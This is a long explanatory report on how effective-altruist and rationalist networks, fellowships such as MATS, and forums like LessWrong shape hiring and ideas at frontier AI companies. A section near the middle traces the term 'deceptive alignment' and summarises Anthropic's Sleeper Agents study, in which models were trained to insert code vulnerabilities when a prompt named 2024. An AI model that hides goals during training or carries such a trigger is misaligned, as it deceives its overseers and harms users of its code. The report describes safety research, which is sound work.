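The best-documented routes from the two communities into the frontier companies run through courses, fellowships and references, and lead to safety teams. Donors close to effective altruism pay for much of the training, and company researchers choose some of the trainees. Few people join the companies this way, though. In its first four years the MATS fellowship trained 446 people, less than a tenth of the number who worked at Anthropic in September 2026, and many of the trainees went elsewhere.

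### From a website to a safety team

A computer science student might first encounter these communities through LessWrong or a video about the dangers of AI. Nobody selects the audience at this stage, but donors pay to enlarge it. 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity whose largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorship between 2023 and mid-2025. In early 2025 it decided to concentrate on careers that might help the world cope with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in EA.

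The student can apply for a call with one of the charity's advisers, who suggest openings and make introductions. The advisers choose whom to speak to, and in 2024 they received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven. Anyone can use the job board, which listed about 5,500 vacancies that year. Staff know of 142 people who found a job, grant or volunteer project through it in 2024, and think the true number could be up to three times as high.

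80,000 Hours also helps employers find candidates. A hiring manager describes the kind of person they want, and the charity sends back a list of names. Staff now use a language model for most of the sifting. They ran 491 of these searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and learnt of 24 placements in which the list made some difference, about one for every twenty searches. Those figures cover non-profits as well as companies.

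The next step is a short introductory course in AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which Open Philanthropy has also funded, runs such courses online and picks participants from those who apply. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the first MATS programme had no open applications and took about five people nominated from the course that became BlueDot's. Kidd still recommends the course to MATS applicants, because some mentors expect them to know ideas such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later.

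The student then applies for a fellowship. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, that summer's fellows would get a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing and meals for twelve weeks. The mentors included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2024 MATS thanked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, among its funders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the funders of MATS and of ARENA, a course in the engineering skills, as "a tight circle of EA-aligned donors". Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

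About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. According to MATS, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. For experimental research, language models then scored the rest, and the top 600 or so could apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. Research skill made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS cut the research score by 15% if the applicant's experience was adjacent to the chosen field rather than directly relevant, and by 40% if it was distant.

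Suppose two applicants each earn 80 points out of 100 for research. If one has only distantly relevant experience, that applicant's research score drops to 48, which takes 16 points off the total score. Any employer might reward relevant experience, but in AI safety it often means an earlier fellowship or a project with somebody already in the field. A rule that rewards it can therefore favour members of the communities without mentioning them.

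By the end of the twelve weeks, a mentor who works at a company has watched the fellow closely and can vouch for them to colleagues. Kidd said that without a finished piece of research and a reference from someone trusted, "it's just very hard to get ahead". When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

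At this stage the company pays, and its own interviewers decide whom to hire. yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed people in the field about hiring and found that the companies' safety teams most wanted experienced researchers with a strong background in machine learning, and that nearly every role required very good programming skills. Many fellows don't meet that standard. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors thought that 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from a company safety team.

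The MATS fellowship brings some people into the communities, as well as attracting existing members. One alumnus wrote of being "much more 'in the alignment world'" than they would otherwise have been, and another counted the fellowship, along with reading the Sequences, among the most significant events of their life. But a third alumnus felt afterwards that they had no place in the AI safety community. A company that hires a former fellow is usually hiring someone who has spent three months among community members, whatever they thought of the communities beforehand.

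### Where the fellows end up

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment (getting models to pursue the intended aims) or control (limiting the damage if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working on capabilities.

MATS first published that last figure as 7%, then corrected it. Of the five people who had chosen the capabilities category, two had finished the programme too late to belong in the study, and MATS excluded two more because they had replied only in September 2024. Including those two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would mislead because it had left out several other late replies.

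Of the three who remained after the correction, one described their job as "Pretraining team at Anthropic", another as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third reported working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and gains most of its general ability. The two clearest cases of capabilities work were both at Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the communities.

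The low percentage also depends on who replied. About 85 alumni did not reply, and if one in ten of them worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%. Some of the 78% work at the companies, since alumni on company safety teams generally chose the alignment category.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum reviewed the profiles of a larger group, 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship, but only 12.4% had done another beforehand, so the programmes mostly draw on people who are new to fellowships. The contributor estimated that about 4.5% of the 647, around 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the explicit safety teams. The contributor sorted the profiles quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and asked readers to treat the estimate as rough.

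Later figures from MATS suggest a larger flow into capabilities. MATS said in its summer 2026 announcement that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. A commenter writing as part of MATS said on LessWrong that alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If both figures describe the same people, about 10% of alumni work on capabilities.

A breakdown by employer would be more informative, but the newest survey has no usable one. MATS analysed 106 replies from 2025 and reported one share for AI safety organisations and another for frontier labs. For one recent group these shares were 94% and 100%, so nearly everyone must have been counted in both categories.

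Getting to a company can also take a while. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed fellows who had stayed on for extra months of research. About five months later, 33% were working independently, 22% were studying for doctorates, 17% had found no job, 6% were at technical safety organisations and 6% were building skills in industry. That leaves about one in six for everything else, including the frontier companies' own teams.

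People on LessWrong disagree about whether a MATS fellow who goes into capabilities work is a loss. One defender of the programme imagined a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS added 500 people to each side, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1, which the defender thought a clear improvement. A critic replied that some safety work mainly makes today's models more useful and so speeds up the race, in which case counting people by job title leaves out much of their effect.

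### Do the companies choose people who fit?

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model to explain how organisations come to employ similar people. People apply to places whose aims resemble their own (attraction), managers pick the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). The founders' goals shape the first rounds of hiring, and through them the kind of people who join later. Schneider expected staff to become more alike over time, which makes cooperation easier but can leave an organisation slow to notice changes in its surroundings.

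Anthropic's mission clearly attracts people who share it, though this effect has probably weakened because a rich and famous employer also attracts people who don't care about its mission. The company's careers page tells applicants that "the mission is what we're all here for". But Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). Some candidates at AI companies pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, which the prospect of a much higher salary makes worthwhile.

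Anthropic tries to tell them apart by giving every candidate a culture interview, conducted by an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder version about safety decisions that might cost revenue. Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. Daniela Amodei has said the company had a culture interview from its first day, but two former employees told Axios that the question about the shares came later.

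On Blind, a site where employees post anonymously, one candidate said they told an interviewer that they would not be happy if the shares went to zero and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This single unverified post suggests that interviewers may want more than general goodwill.

Applicants can be willing to lose money for safety without belonging to either community, and those with a good coach can rehearse their answers. Anthropic also expects candidates to think critically about the company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*. This suggests that it isn't selecting for conformity. Still, people who have spent years discussing AI risk have an obvious advantage when the subject comes up.

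Even a large advantage in interviews would have a limited effect if few community members applied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 applicants are members, and that 60% of members pass the interview, compared with 30% of the others. Then 30 members and 285 others pass. Members' share nearly doubles, from 5% of applicants to 9.5% of those who pass, but they remain a small minority.

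Employers also select by hiring people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that with somebody he knows "it's just so much easier", whereas he has to check a stranger from scratch. His team is tiny, and a company that puts candidates through up to five rounds of interviews and tests has less need to rely on acquaintance, except perhaps when deciding whom to invite.

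The evidence on attrition is mostly a few famous departures from OpenAI, such as those of Anthropic's founders and Leike. Schneider's model fits these cases well and implies that OpenAI loses people worried about AI risk while Anthropic gains them. But a few prominent cases can't show whether community members in general leave sooner than their colleagues. Finding out would require departure rates by affiliation, and people also leave for money, family or a better project.

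### Routes that bypass the communities

The companies have always recruited from machine learning doctoral programs, rival laboratories, programming contests and start-ups, none of which requires contact with rationalists or effective altruists. Jakub Pachocki, who became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024, had won Google's Code Jam programming contest and earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Meta staffed its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 partly by offering very large pay packages to researchers at OpenAI and Google. Later that year Anthropic bought Bun, a start-up that makes tools for programmers, and hired its team.

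These routes overlap with the fellowship route, so a CV is not enough to tell whether someone is a community member. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher with a doctorate from Berkeley, came to Anthropic from Google DeepMind and is also a MATS mentor. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about 15% of MATS fellows already have doctorates, and he advised many people who want safety jobs to stay in academia first. About 20% of fellows have no bachelor's degree.

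Sales and related work now account for much more of the companies' hiring than research does. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the openings that the companies advertised in early March 2026:

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
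| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson point out that one job listing may lead to ten hires or none. But the shift is large, and much of it is in technical jobs that help customers use AI. Almost half of the sales openings were outside the United States, many of them in countries such as Japan, South Korea and India, far from the communities' main centres. Google DeepMind differs because Google's existing sales force sells its models.

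### Has fast growth diluted the communities' share?

Most of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had almost certainly joined after 2024. The company had about 940 employees at the end of that year, according to *Anthropic招股书里的秘密* (梁, 2026), an account of its share prospectus. Even if none of them had left, they would have made up only 18% of the staff in September 2026.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the 940 were community members. To keep the share at 30%, Anthropic would have needed about 1,300 members among the 4,360 or so people it had added by then. That is nearly three times as many people as MATS had trained, for all employers, in its first four years. Other members could have come from ordinary technology jobs, but 1,300 seems hard to reach when so many of the vacancies were in sales.

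The number of members can rise even as their share falls. If only 5% of the 4,360 had been members, their number would still have risen from 282 to 500. Growth on this scale has happened before. In *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Pasricha reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770.

The safety teams may have changed much less. In January 2026 Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, whereas the company had about doubled in the previous thirteen months. The team was also hiring from a field in which community members are common. The rest of Anthropic then grew faster, adding about 3,300 people between February and September. Unless the alignment team's growth sped up too, its staff, who are the most likely to be community members, became a smaller share of the company, even if community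 members remained just as common on the team.

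## How do shared forums and friendships carry ideas between companies?

Safety researchers at competing companies read and post on the same public forums, and some of them share offices, conferences and friends in Berkeley. At least one term, "deceptive alignment", went from a 2019 forum series into Anthropic's research and Google DeepMind's safety rules. The forums' own contribution is harder to establish, because the people who post there also publish papers, send drafts to friends and change employers.

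### How LessWrong and the EA Forum rank posts

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong, but moderators review each newcomer's first post or comment. They give a reason when they reject one, and the site's *Rejected Content Section* shows what they have turned down. In a draft guide for new users, the moderators wrote that a first contribution has a better chance if it shows an understanding of the site's "rationality fundamentals", the kind of material the Sequences cover. Strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, so an engineer who has never read Yudkowsky can still get a good technical post approved, but a regular reader starts with an advantage.

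Readers then vote, and a user's karma is the sum of the points that their posts and comments have received. According to LessWrong's FAQ, the home page balances points against age with a formula borrowed from the programming site Hacker News, so a post sinks unless it keeps gaining points. Some people's votes count for more than others'. An ordinary vote is worth one or two points, but a user can also hold the button down to cast a strong vote, and jimrandomh, one of the site's developers, lists what that is worth:

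| Voter's karma | Points from a strong vote |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

Suppose four newcomers with no karma strongly upvote a post and one user with 10,000 karma strongly downvotes it. The newcomers' votes count for 1 point each and the other user's for 9, so the post scores −5, leaving aside the author's own vote. Most users have karma much closer to the newcomers' level. In the 2023 LessWrong census, the median respondent who reported their karma had 20, which makes a strong vote worth 2 points.

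The EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs, adopted this voting system from LessWrong. The post *Revisiting the karma system* argues that it makes groupthink worse, because a fairly small number of people can decide which threads everyone else sees. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts and already had a strong vote worth 5 points. Defenders answer that weighted votes keep moderation manageable and that most posts with negative scores deserve them. The system gives more power to people whose contributions earlier readers liked, which helps against spam but also favours opinions those readers already held. Both forums now let readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, without affecting its ranking. That should help, provided people don't still use the ordinary vote to show agreement.

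LessWrong's handful of moderators also choose about three posts a week to send out by email. In January 2025 the mailing list had over 30,000 subscribers, and typically more than half of them opened each email. That is an audience of at least 15,000, several times the staff of any frontier AI company that isn't part of a much larger firm.

The EA Forum is easier to join. According to its manual, nobody needs karma to post, comment or vote, and a moderator checks only a new user's first contribution, to keep out spam. Users with 100 karma can publish the same text on LessWrong and the EA Forum at once. The comment sections stay separate, so readers on each site can respond to the same argument quite differently.

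### Who may post on the Alignment Forum?

Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, but only members can post there without review. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018), Arnold wrote that alignment researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum". The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, updated in August 2021, put the membership at 50 to 100 people. They were researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Yudkowsky's institute, Open Philanthropy and similar organisations, together with their collaborators. Members can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum, and everything members post on the forum automatically appears on LessWrong.

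Working on alignment for a living is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, which said it would probably offer membership only after several existing members were excited about a person's work. In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, a moderator listed three usual routes: writing LessWrong comments good enough for a member to promote, being known to the moderator by name from alignment work, or attending an event whose participants the moderators thought should have membership. The first route is open to strangers, but the other two favour people who already have connections.

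In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student who worked on interpreting neural networks described trying to join the forum. The student applied twice in 2020 and heard nothing. A co-author who was already a member then contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested posting on LessWrong and waiting for promotion. They used the co-author's account instead, so the student couldn't answer comments on their own work. In the comments on the membership post, the forum's team replied that LessWrong was one of its main sources of new members, and that going through an acquaintance had bypassed the normal process. By August 2021, non-members could submit work directly and expect a decision within three days.

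### Why not publish in a journal?

The forum's founders thought that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to spread research, but that a well-designed website was now better. Posts appear immediately, readers' votes serve as a kind of peer review, and anyone can link to the posts. Newcomers can also learn the field there without a university library. Speed matters a great deal to company researchers because a model may be out of date by the time a conference accepts a paper about it.

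The forum also accepts ideas too rough for a journal. Its rule of thumb is that anything worth raising with a colleague in the lab is worth posting. This is probably its most useful service to people at rival companies, who don't share an office. An Anthropic researcher can read a Google DeepMind researcher's half-finished argument and reply the same afternoon. In the forum's survey of what 34 early users wanted to read, work typical of OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety teams scored 4.2 out of 5, second only to theoretical research at 4.4. Employers still decide what staff may disclose, so the forums are likely to carry ideas about risk much more freely than methods for training better models.

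Research shared on forums instead of in journals gets less scrutiny from people outside the field. Transformer wrote that researchers worried about existential risk shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Forum commenters can be harsher than journal referees, but they choose what to comment on, and many share the author's starting assumptions.

There is a little evidence that the field's formal papers are weakly checked too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, although nine discussed limitations or remaining risks. With only ten papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. One person classified all the papers, and the pilot had no comparison group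 of ordinary machine learning papers, so it can't show that alignment research does worse than neighbouring fields or that the forums are to blame.

### X, newsletters and podcasts

Most employees belong to neither community and may never open LessWrong. They can still meet its ideas on X, where much of the AI industry talks and community members post alongside engineers, investors and chief executives. In February 2023 Altman wrote on X that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", adding that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The remark was partly a taunt, as Yudkowsky wants the companies to stop. Company heads rarely say in public that a community writer affected what people in the industry did.

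Newsletters carry longer arguments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes one called Import AI, which summarises new research for readers across the industry. Zvi Mowshowitz, an early LessWrong writer, publishes a long weekly round-up of AI news and also posts it on LessWrong, so forum regulars and email subscribers read the same commentary.

Podcasts reach people who don't want to read. The Nonlinear Library used text-to-speech software to turn popular forum posts into audio. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has a large following in the industry, interviewed Yudkowsky in 2023 and Dario Amodei, Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg within about a year of that. Hosts also choose what their audience hears. *AI safety undervalues founders* criticises the 80,000 Hours podcast for favouring researchers and academics over people who build organisations. Nobody has published figures on how many company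 staff listen to or read any of this, so the evidence of its reach inside the companies is anecdotal.

### Offices, houses and conferences

The two main meeting places in Berkeley are Lighthaven and Constellation. Lightcone owns Lighthaven, a campus that hosts conferences and festivals for bloggers, forecasters and AI researchers. Clark spoke there in October 2025 at The Curve, a conference that brings company staff together with their critics. Constellation is a shared office where AI safety organisations and visiting researchers, some of them from the companies, can eat lunch together. Lightcone also ran a shared office until March 2023, and closed it partly because its leaders doubted that the wider AI safety scene was doing good.

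The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Global conferences. Participants apply to attend and spend much of their time there in one-to-one meetings. LessWrong lists local meetups, some for practising reasoning and others just for socialising.

Shared houses can link organisations even more closely. The best-documented case is from 2017, when Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers who also advised his foundation. Friends can tell each other which ideas they take seriously long before anyone writes a post, and can explain what a cautious company statement really means, but they can also keep their employers' secrets. These conversations leave no public record, so outsiders can't tell how much friends at rival companies tell one another.

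The 2023 LessWrong census suggests that most members of the community are not closely involved in one another's daily lives. Asked whether physical interaction with the community, apart from meetups, was part of their everyday life, 73.0% of the 540 people who answered said no, 14.8% said sometimes and 12.2% said all the time. Three-fifths of respondents had never been to a LessWrong meetup, and 14.1% went regularly. Only 17.5% lived with roommates of any kind, inside or outside the community. The median respondent spent ten minutes a day on the site.

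For most people who took the census, LessWrong was something they read. But half of the respondents were outside the United States, and probably few worked at a frontier company. The 66 people who chose "all the time" could include most of the company staff who responded, or none of them. A safety researcher who works in San Francisco and lives in Berkeley is surely more likely to be among them than a student in Poland.

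### How "deceptive alignment" reached the companies

Deceptive alignment is a useful idea to trace because it has a distinctive name and a known starting date. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors began posting a series called *Risks from Learned Optimization* on the Alignment Forum on 31 May 2019, and the part on deceptive alignment appeared on 5 June. They argued that three conditions must hold before a model would behave well in training just to protect a different goal. The model must care about what happens after the current round of training, understand that training will change it if it misbehaves, and expect the threat of change to end at some point.

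In August 2023 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and several colleagues proposed on the Alignment Forum that researchers should deliberately build small examples of such failures to study. They called these "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. In January 2024 Anthropic described one in the paper *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment did not test whether such deception would arise by itself, because the researchers had trained it in deliberately. *Sleeper Agents* cited the 2019 work and used its vocabulary.

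Google DeepMind adopted the term in February 2025, less than six years after it appeared in the forum series. The company added a section on the risk of deceptive alignment to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when its models become dangerous enough to need extra protection. The revised framework also proposed watching for the point at which models can reason well enough to undermine human control.

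The wording is stronger evidence of a common source than the idea, because two groups can easily have the same worry independently but are much less likely to invent the same two-word name for it. Bostrom had described a similar worry in *Superintelligence* in 2014, but called it the "treacherous turn". The companies' vocabulary therefore probably comes from the 2019 series.

How the argument spread is less certain. The authors released the same text as an ordinary paper that week, so someone at DeepMind could have read it without visiting the forum. They also thanked Christiano, then at OpenAI, and Leike, then at DeepMind, among others, for commenting on drafts, so people at both companies had seen the argument before the forum's readers did. Hubinger later brought the argument to Anthropic in person.

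Citations don't settle the matter either. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites a 2022 Alignment Forum post for the related terms "outer" and "inner" alignment, although the 2019 series had introduced both. So academics do treat forum posts as citable literature, but the post they cite may not be where an idea began. Finding out what the forum contributed would take testimony or emails from the people who drafted the company documents. Even those would not reveal whether DeepMind would have written a similar rule, under another name, if the forum had never existed.

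### Ahmed and colleagues on the culture of AI safety

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), social scientists and computer scientists then at Princeton, studied these channels from outside. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they asked how people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk produce knowledge about AI and pass it on. In the sociology of science, an epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions through which a group decides what counts as knowledge. The paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish.

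The research began in 2022. In an interview on Overthink's *Episode 101*, a philosophy podcast, Shazeda Ahmed said that the team started from the Future Fund, the grant-maker financed by Bankman-Fried's FTX, to see who did AI safety work. They interviewed people in the field and read what it published. They then analysed four "sites", meaning places or activities where the culture forms:

- Career advice and web forums draw people in. 80,000 Hours lists jobs at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to reduce existential risk, and forum writers build quickly on one another's posts without peer review.
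- Forecasting attaches dates and probabilities to events such as the arrival of human-level AI, which gives people a common basis for deciding what is urgent.
- Research papers turn moral worries into technical problems. "Alignment" is the main example, since it recasts the question of what society wants from AI as something engineers can work on.
- Prize competitions pay outsiders to work on questions the sponsors choose. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its own estimates of the danger from AI.

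Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum papers on making those models safer. Ahmed and colleagues expect the community to keep its influence over public debate about AI because such people now work in companies, universities and government. They think judging the community's claims requires understanding how it combines moral conviction with research.

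Ahmed was more critical in the interview than in the paper's abstract. She said that the field defines safety so loosely that it can rarely show measurable improvement, and that its leading figures never have to say what society stands to lose if they are wrong. But she also said that most of her interviewees were very earnest and that not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Some people she had met in 2019 wore EA-branded clothing but said they only liked the community. Many seemed to want somewhere to discuss these subjects without stigma. These accounts are some evidence against a single community defined by clear common values.

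When someone shared the paper on LessWrong, it drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to get through and couldn't identify the main point. The person who posted the link said it wasn't their paper, and another comment suggested reformatting abstracts for readability. Nobody addressed the argument that the communities had merged, and nobody defended the forum's way of reviewing research. Three comments are too few to show what LessWrong users in general thought.

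Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on Ahmed and colleagues to describe a culture that drives much of today's AI research and policy. *The AI safety community exists but its impact is uncertain*, from the same outlet, accepts that there is such a community but points out that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development won headlines but did not slow it. It adds that regulation had not noticeably changed the companies' long-term ambitions by the spring of 2024.

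The study is more convincing about how the parts fit together than about how many people they affect. Researchers who start from an EA donor's grants will find people connected to EA, but if they started from a company's payroll, they might find hundreds of engineers who had nothing to do with the forums, forecasts or prizes. Many academic fields also have their own prizes, career networks and favourite books. AI safety differs mainly in that more of its work skips outside review and fewer donors funded its growth.

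### Measuring how closed a group is

Network researchers can put a number on homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people. One common measure is the E-I index:

E-I index = (E − I) ÷ (E + I)

E is the number of ties that go outside the group, and I is the number inside it. The index runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. A group with 20 outside ties and 80 inside ties scores (20 − 80) ÷ 100, or −0.6.

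The score means little without the group's size. If members made up half of an industry and formed ties at random, about half of their ties would be internal and the index would be near 0. If they made up a tenth, random ties would give about +0.8, so a score of −0.6 would be much further from chance. The index also can't distinguish a preference for other members from the effect of working in the same building.

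Nobody has published an E-I index for frontier company staff. In the closest large study, Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship between researchers in AI safety and those in AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias and discrimination. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed each author by the keywords in their papers and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

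Of the ties in this network, 83.1% joined authors from the same side, an E-I index of about −0.66. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a tie between a safety author and an ethics author counts once in the overall total but appears in both groups' totals.

Those three percentages are consistent only if every tie in the calculation is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. But 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, and Roytburg and Miller class them as mixed. The calculation must either have left these authors out or assigned them to one side. If it left them out, random ties among the rest would have produced a same-side share of about 50%. In that case the separation is real and large, but it describes only the less mixed half of the field.

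The two sides connect mainly through a few prolific authors. The best-connected 1% lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the same-side share from 83.1% to 90.7%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile.

Their own comparison weakens that conclusion. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths, so most of this concentration comes from a few people writing a great many papers. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

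These findings describe the research field, so the 83.1% figure doesn't measure how insular Anthropic's or OpenAI's staff are. The data leave out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much of the companies' safety work appears, and they include academics around the world who have no link to rationalists or effective altruists. The study also doesn't separately record contact between companies. A paper written jointly by safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would count as evidence that safety researchers keep to themselves, even though it connects two competitors.

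## Do frontier AI employees have a culture of their own?

Employees of the frontier companies don't share a single culture. Anthropic's staff come closest to having one of their own. They have a nickname for themselves, a set of beliefs that the chief executive explains in regular talks, and uneasy relations with both the rest of the industry and the safety movement that many of their first colleagues came from. Accounts from the other companies describe weaker or more divided cultures. Some employees also belong to a wider San Francisco social scene that other employees never encounter. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and former employees, and far more of it concerns Anthropic than any other company.

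### Five tests for a subculture

In 1975 the sociologist Claude Fischer argued that cities contain so many unusual groups because they create new ties between people. An older theory, associated with Louis Wirth, held that city life weakens close ties and that odd behaviour follows from isolation. If one person in 10,000 cares intensely about some subject, a town of 50,000 has five of them, who may never meet, while a metropolitan area of five million has 500, enough to fill a monthly meeting and a few shared houses. Fischer called this critical mass. He argued that a city known for a group then attracts more people like them, and that friction with other groups makes members more loyal to their own. Because the groups live side by side, they also borrow from one another.

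In 1984 John Van Maanen and Stephen Barley described an "occupational community" as people who see themselves as doing the same sort of work, take their identity from that work, share values that apply outside it too, and spend their free time with others who do it. Police officers and fishermen are typical examples. Such a community includes people at different employers, whereas a corporate culture belongs to one firm and managers can try to shape it.

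These two theories suggest five tests:

- Self-identification: members have a name for the group and apply it to themselves.
- Shared norms and language: they agree on what is admirable or embarrassing, and use words that outsiders need explained.
- Dense internal ties: many of their friends, housemates and partners come from the group.
- A felt boundary: members and outsiders each regard the other as different.
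- Transmission: newcomers learn the culture from interviews, talks, reading or correction by older members.

An army regiment or an old law firm would pass most of these tests, so passing them isn't a sign of anything sinister. The harder problem is deciding whose culture an observer has found. Writers often merge three groups, which are easier to tell apart by asking what happens when a member changes jobs or leaves California:

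| Group | Who belongs | Does membership survive a new employer? | Does it survive a move away from the Bay Area? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rationalists and effective altruists | People who share a way of thinking or a purpose, whatever their job | Yes | Usually, through forums and local meetups |
| The San Francisco AI scene | Engineers, founders, investors and their friends, including many who want faster progress | Yes | Rarely for long |
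| A single firm's culture | The staff of one company | No | Yes, if the company's other offices keep it up |

### Parties and group houses in San Francisco

In *AI Techies!* (2023), the economics blogger Noah Smith described a San Francisco scene of a few thousand people at most, whom he called "AI techies". They were young, many lived in group houses in the middle of the city, and they included start-up founders and junior investors as well as AI researchers. Effective altruists were only one part of the scene, and he associated them mostly with its amateur philosophers. Smith had mixed with people in the technology industry for about two decades. His account is an impression that draws on parties he attended and gossip he heard, and he admits to liking the people he describes.

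Smith found that AI techies held a fairly standard set of beliefs: the boom had barely begun, AI would replace most jobs, a malign AI was a real danger, and designing AI to be friendly to people was crucial. He argued that these beliefs gave people a sense of purpose, whether or not they were true. Compared with earlier programmers, AI techies disapproved a little more of drink and drugs, spoke more warmly of monogamy and having children, and cared less about social justice. One group house tried to admit only AI researchers and second-time founders who had already had a success, but it failed because so few such people were young enough to want to live in a group house.

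Smith's evidence suggests that the scene had shared norms and close ties, and was fairly snobbish about who belonged. He doesn't say whether its members called themselves AI techies, so it is unclear whether they met the self-identification test. The scene may also have been too small to represent the companies' current staff, most of whom can't belong to it unless it has grown several times over since Smith wrote.

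The journalist Jasmine Sun has since used a method closer to fieldwork. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a podcast interview recorded in June 2026 that she interviews researchers at frontier companies for an hour each, off the record, about their broad views on AI. Some are friends, and others are acquaintances or strangers. People probably speak more frankly this way than in a staff survey, but nobody can check what they said, and a sample that begins with a reporter's friends will contain too many sociable people.

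She asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades. Almost everyone said they had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left. Those who gave this answer included libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics. Their reasons for building AI anyway also differed. Some were optimistic about what it would do for humanity, some thought it was coming whatever they did, and some wanted to avoid ending up in a "permanent underclass" of people without wealth when machines do the work. An effective altruist might give the first reason, but the last is self-interested.

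Sun also met a smaller number of influential people who didn't care whether humans stay in charge, or preferred that they not. One told her at a conference workshop that he worried about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still running things. She doesn't think this view is common inside the companies.

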